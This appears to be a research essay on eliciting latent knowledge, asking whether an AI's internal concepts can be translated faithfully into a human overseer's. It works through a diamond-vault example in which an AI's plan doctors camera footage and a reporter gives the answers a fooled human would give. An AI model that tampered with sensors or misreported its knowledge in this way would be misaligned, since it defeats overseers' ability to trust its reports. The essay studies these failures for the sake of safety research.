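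The standard model of unawareness can't represent an overseer who takes a clean picture as proof that the diamond is safe when it is gone. Schipper, following Heifetz and colleagues, requires that whatever the true state is, its projection must be among the states that the agent considers possible. An agent can then be ignorant of a great deal but can never "know" something false. This overseer meets the requirement only because they still give a 1 in 10,000 chance that the diamond is gone. If they were certain it was safe, they would rule out the projection of the true state. The overseer's error comes from having formed their own beliefs without *T*, whereas erasing *T* from the AI's beliefs still leaves the correct figure of 0.1 for the question the overseer asked.

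An overseer can be confidently wrong without lacking a concept. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by rating videos of its attempts. The raters sometimes believed that the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it. They all knew what it means for one thing to be in front of another, but the viewing angle misled them.

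The overseer may be only partly unaware, since they have the concept of tampering even if they have never thought of this kind. Halpern and Piermont (2018), in *Partial Awareness*, study people who have a concept without being aware of the properties that define it. Someone may have read in a magazine that quantum computers can factor integers faster than ordinary ones, without having any idea of the quantum states they rely on. That person can still know that some property separates the two kinds of machine. The overseer can likewise suspect that footage can be falsified in a way they have never thought of. Halpern and Rêgo represent this kind of suspicion by adding a "virtual move" to a player's picture of the game. It stands for a move the player can't describe, followed by the player's best guess at how things would turn out. They suggest that in a war, believing that the enemy has such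 a move might encourage one side to seek peace.

In the vault, suspicion of this general kind helps less than one might hope. Let *q* be the chance that a theft would leave a clean picture. With even odds of theft, the overseer's answer is

P(safe | clean) = 1 / (1 + *q*)

Raising *q* from 0.0001 to 0.1 brings the answer down to 0.91. If the overseer stops trusting the camera altogether, *q* is 1 and the answer is 0.5, where they started. Distrusting the camera alone can't get them to 0.1, because they also need to know that this plan makes theft likely.

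Yet the overseer could learn all of this in words they already have. Suppose someone they trust tells them that under this plan the odds of theft are 10 to 1, and that a theft would leave a clean picture about 90% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that there was no theft, given a clean picture, as 1 / (1 + 10 × 0.9) = 0.1. The overseer can understand this answer without knowing about transistors, even though they got the wrong answer because they lacked that concept.

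Halpern and Piermont find something similar in contracts. A buyer who can't articulate the difference between two types of quantum computer can't write a contract that specifies the type she wants. But if she knows that one company sells only the other type, she can insist on the right to return anything that turns out to be that company's product, using the company's name in place of the property she can't describe. An overseer who asks "Does the footage show what is really in the room?" relies on a broad concept in the same way, and the question covers the transistor effect without mentioning it.

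### How the AI's vocabulary relates to the overseer's

In the transistor example, the AI has all of the overseer's variables and one more, so its states refine the overseer's. Unawareness structures describe this arrangement well. *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* (2023) gives each space a subset of one overall vocabulary. In *Interactive Unawareness Revisited*, a state and its projection must agree on every sentence in the smaller language. Anyone with both vocabularies written out in this form can find the projection by crossing out the extra words.

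Crossing out words doesn't work in the example where the AI has a node for every position in space and the overseer has a single node for where the diamond is, because the diamond's location isn't one of the AI's variables. The AI's states still refine the overseer's, since the contents of every position determine where the diamond is, but someone has to construct the function that looks it up. With a large and unfamiliar model, constructing this function is most of the work of ontology identification, and the theory of unawareness offers little help with it.

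The AI might also have dropped some of the overseer's variables, so that neither vocabulary refines the other. Christiano and colleagues consider this possibility when they imagine searching for the change to the human's Bayes net that would most improve its predictions. They hope the search would add an account of transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. In the worst case, the best net discards all of the familiar nodes. It might also keep their names but change their meanings, which is at least as bad, and worse if nobody notices. If the remaining variables no longer determine where the diamond is, there is no projection from the AI's states to the overseer's.

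Heifetz and colleagues would still place a richer space above both vocabularies, with a projection down to each. But their own example of the owner and the buyer shows that these projections may not be enough to translate between the vocabularies. Suppose the buyer plays the part of the AI, and her state is (N), in which the firm's product has a new use. The richer states above it, (N, L) and (N, not L), project to (L) and (not L) in the owner's vocabulary, so the owner learns nothing about the lawsuit from them. A probability distribution over the full space could help if lawsuits and new uses tended to go together, but neither the owner nor the buyer has one, because neither can describe the states it would cover.

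Finally, one of the overseer's terms might refer to nothing, as "miasma" did when doctors blamed bad air for disease. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that maps to nothing in one's model of the world. They define an honest answer as the value that the answerer's own model makes most probable, so the definition doesn't apply to a variable the model doesn't contain. Unawareness structures also fail here, because their projections must be surjective. If nothing in the AI's vocabulary would count as miasma, no state projects to "there is miasma in the room". If nobody can say what would count, the projection can't be defined at all.

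When the AI has dropped some human variables, or a human term refers to nothing, the standard theory assumes the projections between vocabularies, which are what is in dispute. *Awareness Logic* (2020) gives the usual definition, in which the projections are basic components of a model, alongside the spaces and their order. Whoever builds the model writes them down at the start. This is reasonable for shares and lawsuits, because the economist understands both parties' vocabularies and can see how they fit together. In ELK, there may be nobody who understands both vocabularies well enough to do this.

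Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why anyone should expect such functions to exist. Their intuition is that both models predict well because each corresponds in some way to reality, so a translation should go from the AI's model to reality and from there to the human's. This has the same structure as the route through a richer space, but the economist can stipulate that space, while here someone has to argue for it.

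Lang and Forré do not settle the matter either, though they give an exact definition of translation in one setting. They describe a person's ontology as a function λ, which takes a full course of events ξ and gives the strength of each feature that the person cares about. If λ′ is the corresponding function for another set of features, a linear ontology translation is a matrix Ψ with

Ψλ′(ξ) = λ(ξ) for every possible ξ

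If such a matrix exists and also converts beliefs about observations correctly, then a model built on the other features can represent both what the person values and how they would rate what they see. This result assumes that a translation exists and that each of the person's features has a definite strength in every course of events, including those no person could evaluate.

### Missing concepts or missing computation

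Someone could accept the numbers for the transistor attack but argue that the overseer lacks only computation, not a concept. Halpern and Rêgo take this idea seriously and mention chess, where both players understand every legal move but neither can foresee all the consequences. If "unaware" can mean "unable to compute", chess players are unaware of many of those consequences. Friedl and colleagues mention that an AI might know more than a person simply because it has more computing power, but they set this possibility aside by assuming that every agent makes the best use of its own model.

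Lang and Forré give a cleaner example of this than chess. A person rates several blocks of code, one of which contains a security vulnerability. They see all the code and know what a vulnerability is, but they miss this one and rate the block as if it were safe. If they notice no vulnerability in any block, their ratings don't reveal whether they like or dislike vulnerabilities, and a system that learns from the ratings might end up rewarding vulnerabilities. Adding a block with a vulnerability the person does notice removes the ambiguity, even though they still misjudge the earlier block, provided the system also knows which features the person believes each block has. This remedy works because the person already had the concept of a vulnerability.

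The rival reading has some merit for transistors. Transistors obey physics, and an overseer who accepts the right physical laws has, in a sense, accepted everything that follows from them. Perhaps they missed the effect the way a chess player who knows the rules can miss a checkmate.

One way to separate the two readings is to ask whether perfect inference in the overseer's own model would correct the answer. Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that takes the human's existing Bayes net and computes the exact probabilities of all its nodes, given the footage and the actions. Suppose the AI's plan exploits a bug in the camera's software, one of a hundred that a person could think of if they went looking. An observer who considers three of them, finds nothing and trusts the footage would be wrong for lack of computation, since perfect inference would consider all hundred and discover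 the bug that the plan exploits.

In the transistor case, perfect inference would not change the overseer's 0.9999. That figure was already the exact result of applying Bayes' rule to two variables, and nothing in the overseer's model links the plan to the camera's memory. For the same reason, a human simulator with unlimited computing power would still report that the diamond was safe.

The result depends on what counts as the overseer's own model. If the model includes a complete physics that the overseer endorses but can't use, perfect inference would derive the transistor effect, so the overseer lacked computation rather than a concept. If it includes only the variables they actually reason with, they lack a concept. Christiano and colleagues avoid the difficulty by stipulating that the attack relies on principles people don't understand. A real attack might well rely on principles that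 some people understand but nobody has thought to apply to cameras, and that case could reasonably be classified either way.

A false belief can also cause a wrong answer that survives perfect inference, even when no concept is missing. An engineer might know all about the transistor effect but be certain, mistakenly, that the camera's chips are immune to it. Perfect inference from that belief would still lead her to the wrong answer about the diamond. But we could tell from her bets that she has the concept, because she would gladly take a contract that pays only if the effect doesn't occur, while that condition would mean nothing to the overseer.

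## The case that a correct translation exists

An honest answer requires some function that maps the AI's variables to the overseer's, whatever caused the overseer's mistake. Christiano and colleagues expect the two models to be linked through reality, since both correspond to it in some way. Other researchers have tried to turn this intuition into a procedure or a theorem.

### By way of reality

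Let *g*(*s*) be the set of real situations that fit the AI's state *s*, and let *h* give the overseer's description of any real situation. The translation sends *s* to the description that *h* gives for the members of *g*(*s*), which is well defined if *h* describes them all the same way. An AI that records what is at every position in space easily meets this condition. An AI that recorded only the weight on the pedestal would fail it, because a diamond and a fake of the same weight fit the same state but get different descriptions.

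A translation exists if the AI's state determines the answer to the overseer's question, or at least its probability. But if swapping the diamond for a fake would never affect any observation, a predictor could ignore the swap without losing accuracy.

The weak point of this argument is that nobody can compute *g* or *h*, because both refer to reality itself and not to anyone's model of it. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't define the translating functions precisely. They think a better philosophical account might be one way to solve ELK, but may not be necessary. Meanwhile they work on examples where anyone can tell what the direct translator should do, such as one set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. If a training strategy succeeded on all the clear cases, they would move on to cases where it's unclear what an honest reporter should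 answer.

### Matching how two models behave

De Blanc compares the two models directly, without reference to reality. He expects a good match for much the same reason, since two models that resemble the same reality should resemble each other.

Each of his models has a finite number of hidden states. At every step, the model takes in the agent's action, moves to a new hidden state with some probability, and produces a sensor reading. Let *T*ˣ be the matrix of probabilities for moving between states after action *x*, and *A* the matrix of probabilities for each reading in each state, with subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one. The map φ takes new states to old ones and may be probabilistic. A second map, which he writes φ⁻¹ even though it may not be a true inverse, runs the other way. His program looks for the pair that minimizes

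Σₓ D(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + D(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ D(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The first term compares the new model's prediction of an action's result with the prediction obtained by translating the starting state into the old model, predicting the result there, and translating that prediction back. The second term compares sensor readings, and the last two repeat both comparisons in the opposite direction.

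The corridor example, in which an agent learns that its corridor has five places, not four, shows that the match between the old and new models depends on what the agent can sense. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In the best of ten runs, translating from the new model to the old one and back returned both ends to themselves. The middle place returned to itself only 28% of the time and otherwise almost always became a neighbouring place. The agent's goal survived translation because it concerned the right-hand end, which the sensors identify.

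Christiano and colleagues argue that this reliance on sensors makes the method fail when someone tampers with them. Suppose the overseer's model of the vault has only two states, "safe" and "gone", and gives a theft a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving clean footage. The AI's model has a third state, in which the diamond is gone and a doctored camera shows it in place. Mapping that state to "gone" adds a penalty of log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 bits to the second term of the formula, because clean footage is so unlikely after a theft in the overseer's model. Mapping it to "safe" adds no penalty there, so the best match translates a successful deception as "safe".

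### Natural latents

Two models can make exactly the same predictions using completely different internal variables, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which variables avoid this problem. They point out that people do share concepts in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings almost completely before they hear the word. Wentworth and Lorell also cite similarities between the internal representations of different neural networks. In their view, there was still no guarantee that variables in different models would correspond.

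Their theorem is about two agents who predict the same two observables, *X*₁ and *X*₂. These might be readings from different places or different times. Let the overseer's model explain them with a latent variable *C*, and the AI's model with a latent variable *L*. The theorem uses three conditions:

- Agreement: P(*X*₁, *X*₂) is the same in both models.
- Mediation: P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *L*) = P(*X*₁ | *L*) × P(*X*₂ | *L*). For anyone who knows *L*, learning one observable says nothing more about the other.
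- Redundancy: *C* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) with probability 1, for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. Either observable is enough to work out *C*.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Suppose a dealer picks a suit, draws a card from it, puts the card back, and draws from the same suit again. The suit is a natural latent over the two cards, because either card reveals it (redundancy) and, once it is known, the first card doesn't help in guessing the second (mediation). The colour satisfies redundancy but not mediation, because someone who knows only that the cards are red can still learn from a first heart that the second card will be a heart. Whether the first card is a queen satisfies neither condition.

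The central result is that if *L* mediates and *C* is redundant, *C* is a function of *L*. Information shared by the two observables has to pass through the mediator, and redundancy means that both observables carry all the information about *C*. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, but the exact case also has a short proof in symbols. Fix a value *l* of the AI's latent. By mediation, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are then independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too. Yet both are equal to *C*. For any value *c*,

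P(*C* = *c* | *l*) = P(*f*₁(*X*₁) = *c* | *l*) × P(*f*₂(*X*₂) = *c* | *l*) = P(*C* = *c* | *l*)²

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so once *l* is fixed, *C* has just one possible value. The proof requires agreement because *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are equal in the overseer's model, and the proof needs them to be equal in the AI's.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose the overseer wants a mediator *C* that is a function of the AI's latent whichever mediator the AI uses. Then *C* must also be redundant, so natural latents are the only mediators with this guarantee. The AI could use *X*₁ itself as its latent, because *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given *X*₁. *C* would then have to be a function of *X*₁, and by the same argument a function of *X*₂. If both agents use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other.

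For ELK, the overseer's concept only has to satisfy redundancy, as long as the AI's latent satisfies mediation. An AI that tracks the suit can always report the colour to the overseer. It can't report whether the first card was a queen, because the second card didn't depend on that and the AI had no need to represent it.

Two observables have an exact natural latent only if each determines some common quantity and the two are independent once that quantity is known. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting cases to be approximate, like the temperature of a gas. Any medium-sized portion of the gas gives a good estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motions in two well-separated portions are nearly independent.

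### Two thousand coin flips

In their worked example, a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. Suppose the AI's latent is the exact bias and the overseer has only a cruder concept: whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch.

Mediation holds exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias, but redundancy holds only approximately. If the bias is 0.6, the chance that either batch has more tails than heads is less than one in a billion. If it is 0.51, the two batches disagree on whether heads or tails is more common over a third of the time. Averaged over all biases, they disagree about 2% of the time.

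Wentworth and Lorell measure the error by conditional entropy, H(*C* | *X*), the average number of bits of uncertainty about *C* that remain for someone who knows *X*. It is 0 if *X* settles *C*, and at most 1 if *C* is a yes-or-no matter. Their general bound is

H(*C* | *L*) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where ε_med is the error in mediation and ε_red is the error in redundancy. Here ε_med is 0. A short computer script gives 0.058 bits for the uncertainty about the first batch's majority that remains after seeing the second batch, so the bound is about 0.12 bits. The first batch settles its own majority exactly, and allowing for that cuts the bound to 0.058. A direct calculation of H(*C* | *L*) gives about 0.04, so the theorem is not far off.

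*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an essay on the same conditions, leaves open whether low entropy implies that some definite function of *L* usually gives the right value of *C*. A standard inequality shows that it does. Guessing the most likely value of *C* given *L* is wrong with a probability of at most half the entropy in bits, so at 0.12 bits the guess is wrong at most 6% of the time.

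But this is an average, so a low value gives little protection against rare disasters. If the overall uncertainty is *H* bits, the uncertainty within a class of situations with total probability *q* can be as high as *H*/*q* bits. An average of 0.001 bits is compatible with complete ignorance about a yes-or-no question in situations that come up once in a thousand. In the vault, those rare situations might be the clever thefts.

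### An AI that predicts better

A capable AI is quite likely to violate the agreement condition, since people build such systems largely because they predict better than people do. In the discussion under the online version of *Natural Latents*, the authors acknowledge that the theorem does not always hold when the two agents agree only approximately. One reader pointed out that if it did, some approximate mapping would have to connect a human's latents to a superintelligent AI's wherever the human's predictions are not much worse than the AI's. In reply, the authors accepted this inference but repeated that the theorem is not robust enough. A variant based on Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which measures information by the length of computer programs, does tolerate approximate agreement.

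Part of the original result holds without the variant. The agents have to agree only about *X*₁ and *X*₂, so an overseer and an AI that disagree about thefts might still agree about the temperature of the room. The proof uses this agreement only to show that if *C* is redundant in the overseer's model, it is also redundant in the AI's. If somebody could check directly that *C* is redundant according to the AI's predictions, the proof would hold however bad the overseer's predictions were.

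The transistor attack fails this check. Suppose the vault has two cameras and the transistor effect corrupts both. In the overseer's model, footage from either camera nearly settles whether the diamond is safe. In the AI's model, with the earlier illustrative numbers (odds of theft at 10 to 1 and a 0.9 chance of the effect), footage from one camera still leaves about 0.43 bits of uncertainty about the diamond. The theorem then allows an error of up to 0.85 bits, which guarantees nothing, because the AI had only 0.44 bits of uncertainty before it considered any footage.

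The AI in this example has a variable for the diamond, so a translation still exists, though the theorem gives no reason to expect one. The theorem does guarantee that the AI's latents determine whether the cameras show a diamond, since that is redundant across the two cameras. Unfortunately, a human simulator relies on this same variable.

The overseer might do better by choosing observables that are parts of the world rather than sensor readings. *X*₁ and *X*₂ could be the arrangements of atoms in the top and bottom halves of the stone on the pedestal. Either half would be enough to determine whether the stone is diamond or glass, and the theorem doesn't require anyone to observe either one. Another reader suggested a similar approach, in which the overseer and the AI would start with the same predictions about some future observables and the AI would then learn more. The overseer could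 then infer the redundant latent from the AI's latent without ever seeing the observables.

The authors replied that they would expect the robustness problem to appear in this kind of updating. That fits the point about averages, because learning that a clever theft is under way puts the AI in a rare class of situations where the redundancy error may be large. Another difficulty is that both models must contain the two halves of the stone, and someone has to find them among the AI's variables. Finding them is a smaller version of the problem the theorem was supposed to solve. The same reader noted that people often care about things that data from typical sensors doesn't come close to determining.

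Wentworth and Lorell claim that two agents who want to communicate can use words for natural latents and know that a translation exists in principle, but that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. According to one of the replies, anyone trying to apply the theory directly to large language models is probably very confused.

### Linear translation from understood cases

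Lang and Forré assume that a translation exists and ask what it takes to use it. Their translation is linear, so each of the person's features is a weighted sum of the AI's features. They also assume that the person's overall rating of a course of events is a weighted sum of the person's features.

For a small version in the vault, suppose the AI has three features: the hours the diamond spends in the left half of the vault, the hours it spends in the right half, and the hours during which someone is tampering with the camera. The overseer has two, the hours the diamond spends in the vault and the hours of tampering. The translation is the matrix

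Ψ = [1 1 0; 0 0 1]

with rows separated by a semicolon. The first row adds the left-half and right-half hours, and the second copies the hours of tampering. The overseer gives a night 1 point for each hour that the diamond is in the vault and takes away 2 for each hour of tampering. These are three nights that the overseer understands completely:

| Night | AI's features (left, right, tampering) | Overseer's features (in vault, tampering) | Rating |
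|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | (8, 0, 0) | (8, 0) | 8 |
| Open theft after six hours | (0, 6, 0) | (6, 0) | 6 |
| Clumsy tampering, then theft | (4, 0, 2) | (4, 2) | 0 |

Given the AI's features and the ratings, a system can solve for the value of each feature. The first night gives 1 point per hour for the left half, the second gives 1 for the right half, and the third, combined with those two values, gives −2 for tampering. If the overseer reports their own two features for each night instead of an overall rating, the same three nights determine all six entries of Ψ.

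Now suppose a thief takes the diamond after an hour and doctors the footage for the remaining seven. The AI's features are (1, 0, 7), so the system scores the night as 1 − 14 = −13. The overseer, who sees a diamond on the screen for all eight hours, would score it as 8.

The system can do this because the new night is a linear combination of the understood ones:

(1, 0, 7) = 3.5 × (4, 0, 2) − 1.625 × (8, 0, 0)

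The same combination of ratings is 3.5 × 0 − 1.625 × 8 = −13. Lang and Forré prove more generally that if every possible course of events is a linear combination of the cases a person has rated, as the person understood them, then the ratings determine the value of every course of events, including those no person could judge.

The cases have to vary in the AI's features as well as in the person's. Without the second night, the overseer's two features still vary independently, but the value of an hour in the right half is unknown. Lang and Forré show that replacing a person's features with a richer set can never reduce the ambiguity and may increase it. Prior knowledge can make up for missing cases. Knowing that the overseer doesn't care which half of the vault the diamond is in, for example, would make the first and third nights enough. One of Lang and Forré's examples uses this kind of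 symmetry. A person watches a robot hand and a button on a small grid from below, so positions that differ only in height look the same. Knowing that the person doesn't care about the orientation of the scene is enough to recover what they want.

The system also needs information about what the overseer believed in each case. Suppose the overseer rated the clever theft during training and gave it 8. A system that matched this rating to the true features, (1, 0, 7), and already valued an hour in the left half at 1 would infer that an hour of tampering is worth +1, and would then reward tampering. If it instead matched the rating to the ordinary night the overseer had pictured, (8, 0, 0), the rating would do no harm.

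Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal. They suggest starting with problems where the person only lacks information, so that the AI has no advantage in interpreting what the person does see. For other problems, the system might approximate the person's beliefs by prompting the AI to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version of the AI that might share the person's blind spots.

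The result is exact only if the AI is capable enough that its features determine everything the person cares about. Lang and Forré give the example of a person who cares about the truth of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was unproved when they wrote. They have no version of the theorem for approximately correct translations or for people whose ratings are not linear in their features. They support the linearity assumption with experiments on language models.

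The transistor attack is a problem even if a perfect linear translation exists. Suppose the AI has one feature for hours of clumsy tampering and another for hours of tampering through the transistor effect. The correct translation adds the two to get the overseer's hours of tampering. But the overseer has never recognised a night with the second kind, so no rating depends on it, and a translation that gives the transistor feature zero weight fits the understood cases just as well.

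## The case that translation may be missing or not unique

The translation that gives the transistor feature zero weight is one of many wrong translations that fit every case the overseer understands. Lang and Forré limit the number of these translations by allowing only weighted sums. Without a limit like this, a flexible reporter can find a reading of the predictor's internal state that makes all the overseer's training answers true, even if it is badly wrong about what the internal quantities stand for.

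### Cheap truth

In logic, a model of a set of sentences is a collection of objects plus a dictionary that makes all the sentences true. The dictionary assigns an object to each name and a group of objects to each predicate. In ELK, the sentences are the overseer's training answers, the objects are quantities inside the predictor, and the reporter supplies the dictionary. Making the sentences true in this sense is easy, because the dictionary can be whatever suits them. Ordinary translation systems are trained on pairs of matching phrases in both languages, but in ELK all the corrections come from the overseer's side.

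Suppose the predictor tracks whether the diamond is on the pedestal, *d*, and whether something is pressing on the pedestal's weight sensor, *w*. The overseer asks "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", and the reporter has to find the quantity the question is about.

| Case | *d* | *w* | Answer if the question is about *d* | Answer if the question is about *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, quiet night | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
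| Training, open theft | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Deployment, glass copy of equal weight | 0 | 1 | No | Yes |

Both readings fit the training cases. A reporter that uses the second reading accurately reports the quantity its dictionary picks out, without simulating a human. A guarantee that reporters never misreport what they find would therefore not help. Friedl and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity with computer code, where "the code is correct" and "an engineer would call the code correct" differ only when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

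The overseer can remove this ambiguity by putting a lump of lead on the pedestal and labelling the result. But the number of possible readings grows very quickly. Ten yes-or-no quantities have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of values. If the overseer has labelled 500 of those combinations, 2⁵²⁴ functions from combinations to answers fit all the labels. For any unlabelled combination, exactly half of these functions give the answer yes. If every function is allowed and none is preferred, the overseer can't use the labels to infer anything about unlabelled cases.

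A reporter could even build a dictionary to fit answers chosen in advance. Gödel's completeness theorem shows that any consistent set of first-order sentences has a model, and logicians can construct one from the sentences themselves. A reporter might similarly work out what the overseer would say, then build a dictionary that makes it true of the predictor's internal state. Its answers would be those of a human simulator, although it would technically be translating. This is even easier if the predictor already has a variable for what the overseer believes, because the dictionary can map "the diamond is safe" to "the overseer believes that the diamond is safe". A direct translator must therefore be the intended function from the AI's variables to the overseer's, not just any such function, and the training answers don't determine which one is intended.

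### Putnam's swap and Quine's rabbit

Philosophers raised the same difficulty about human language. Around 1980, Hilary Putnam argued that fixing which sentences are true cannot fix what their words refer to. Suppose a rule swaps objects around so that each has a stand-in, and the diamond's stand-in is an egg in someone's kitchen. If "the diamond" refers to the egg, and "is in the vault" applies to a thing whenever the object it stands in for is in the vault, then "The diamond is in the vault" is true in exactly the same circumstances as before. If all the other words change in the same way, the same holds for every other sentence.

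W. V. O. Quine made a related argument in 1960 about a linguist studying an unknown language. A speaker says "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The linguist could translate this as "rabbit" or as "undetached part of a rabbit", and could keep either translation by adjusting how they translate the rest of the language. Quine concluded that incompatible translation manuals can fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact determines which manual is correct.

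These arguments are a limited threat in the vault example because ELK requires only that the answers be unique, which is a weaker requirement than unique reference. A reporter that used Putnam's swapped dictionary would still report the diamond gone exactly when it was gone, and undetached rabbit parts turn up exactly when rabbits do. Either translation would give an overseer correct answers. The weight sensor, by contrast, is a problem because *w* and *d* differ in a case that matters.

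Putnam also responded to the claim that causal connections determine what words refer to. He argued that this only adds words such as "cause" to the theory, and that a swapped dictionary can reinterpret those too. His response works less well against a training method, because a penalty on reporters that ignore the predictor's causal structure affects which reporter training produces, however anyone interprets the word "cause". The practical difficulty is finding a constraint that excludes the bad readings.

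### Matching causes as well as answers

One candidate is to require that the translation match how the predictor's parts influence one another. *ELK Thought Dump* considers looking for a part of the predictor whose causal structure resembles that of a person's model of, for example, a hurricane. This works for a simulation that runs forwards, where changing the air pressure in one place has the right effects on the wind later. It fails for a predictor that reasons backwards from evidence, because a new sensor reading changes the predictor's estimate of what happened earlier, whereas in the world the present doesn't affect the past.

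The essay then proposes that a reporter should also be able to modify the predictor so that it reasons as if some event had happened. The overseer asks separate questions without telling the reporter which change was made, and checks whether the answers fit together. Plain human simulation fails this test. But a bad reporter could set aside a section of the predictor as a notepad, write the change there, and read it back before each answer. It could then give the answers a human would give if told about the change, and the only clue would be that it always reads from the same section of the predictor.

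*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved a more general result about causal abstraction, a common way to define what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. To test a network, researchers choose a map that re-expresses each layer's activity as new variables without losing information, and assign some of those variables to each step of the algorithm. They then run the network on one input, replace the variables for one step with their values from another input, and convert the result back into network activity. If the network's output changes as the algorithm's would, the network passes the test.

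Under the theorem's fairly weak assumptions, if the map can be any invertible function, then for any network and any algorithm, some map makes the network pass perfectly as an implementation of that algorithm. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with random, untrained weights on completing sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. The models couldn't do this at all, yet the researchers found maps under which the models passed 100% of the tests, so even a perfect causal match can be an artefact of the map.

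Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect this theorem to earlier arguments by Putnam and John Searle meant to show that a naive definition of computation makes it trivial for a physical system to run a program. They accept that the network carries out the algorithm in a minimal sense, but deny that every such reading explains what the network does.

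One of their examples is a task with two pairs of pictures. The correct answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. One system checks each pair and compares the results. A second system checks the first pair and computes the final answer directly from all four pictures, so it has no variable for whether the second pair matches. But anyone can work that out from the second system's results, because the second pair matches exactly when the first check and the final answer are the same. On a permissive definition, the second system carries out the first system's algorithm, though many people would feel that it doesn't.

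Geiger and colleagues would choose between readings by how well they predict behaviour on new inputs. If a child solves the task with faces by judging sameness in general, the child should also solve it with arrows that point up or down. A map built only to fit the tested inputs gives no reason to expect this. A reading is more likely to carry over to new inputs if it relies on quantities the system itself uses, which is one reason to prefer linear maps. Sutter and colleagues note that their triviality problem doesn't arise if only linear maps are allowed. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, although Geiger had helped to find non-linear representations in small recurrent networks.

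Some non-uniqueness is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that one circuit can have several interpretations at different levels of abstraction, and accepts this in order to be able to compare interpretations at all. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "these carbon atoms are in these positions" are both good interpretations of the same state, and can't lead to conflicting answers about the diamond.

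### Words that fit nothing

A sceptic might instead argue that some of the overseer's words can't be translated because they have no counterpart in the AI's model. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives several reasons to expect this. There may be many ways to sort the world into kinds, and human needs and brains have influenced which ones people use. A more capable system might also find concepts that are more useful than ours or closer to the truth. According to the essay, an AI's concepts will probably drift far from ours in mathematics and fundamental physics, but probably not for ordinary objects. For example, there may be no better way to tell dogs from other animals than by the features people already use.

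The philosopher Thomas Kuhn similarly argued that scientists working in different paradigms cannot fully map each other's claims onto a shared description, according to the summary of his view in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026).

The opposing view is that all neural systems develop the same concepts once they are large enough. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists several theories that support some form of this view, including natural latents, and concludes that if it is true, concepts that people and machines don't share should become less of a problem as systems grow. There is little direct evidence to test either view. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most interpretability research looks for concepts that people readily understand, and researchers have done little to identify concepts that matter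 to a model but fit no human category.

To show that a translation is missing, the sceptic needs a human word for which nothing in the AI's model determines whether it applies. The best candidates are words from mistaken theories. Strange concepts in the AI are not enough, because the diamond's location may still follow from the state of the AI's model even if that model uses some exotic physics.

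Christiano and colleagues describe an AI that attributes flu to invisible viruses and overseers who attribute it to miasma. Ten people fall ill after a party, and miasma is the overseers' only explanation for such a cluster. Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to answer that miasma was present, because something real produces these clusters and allows people to make confident judgments about them. Suppose instead that a terrorist obtains the guest list and poisons all ten people. The overseers may again infer that there was miasma, but here the AI should say that there wasn't, because the illnesses had a different cause and match the usual pattern only by coincidence.

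On this account, "miasma" refers to whatever normally causes the illnesses that people explain by miasma. This rule is sensible and gives the AI something to say. But people who believed in miasma also thought that it came from rotting matter, so they would expect it to disappear if someone cleared away the rubbish. If "miasma" refers to a virus, clearing the rubbish may do nothing. The translation keeps the connection with clusters of illness and gives up the connection with rot, and someone has to decide that the first matters more. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are fuzzy. They would not accept a case about miasma as a counterexample to a training strategy, because the human theory isn't rich enough for unambiguous statements. They regard the right answer as a question for philosophy rather than machine learning.

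In another of their cases, which involves no mistaken medical theory, the AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, while the overseers think in terms of solid objects that persist. At 7:06 someone asks whether this is the same chair they were sitting on a minute ago. Nothing in the fields is labelled as a persisting chair, and every part of them has changed. Christiano and colleagues still want the answer to be yes, because people use "it is the same chair" to explain why the chair at 7:06 looks almost exactly like the chair at 7:05.

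If someone secretly replaced the chair at 7:05 with one chosen to look identical, it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. This explanation would be wrong even if the replacement relied on principles that nobody present could understand. If someone instead replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute, people could reasonably disagree about whether it was still the same chair, but it would be just as wrong to say that nothing had happened to it.

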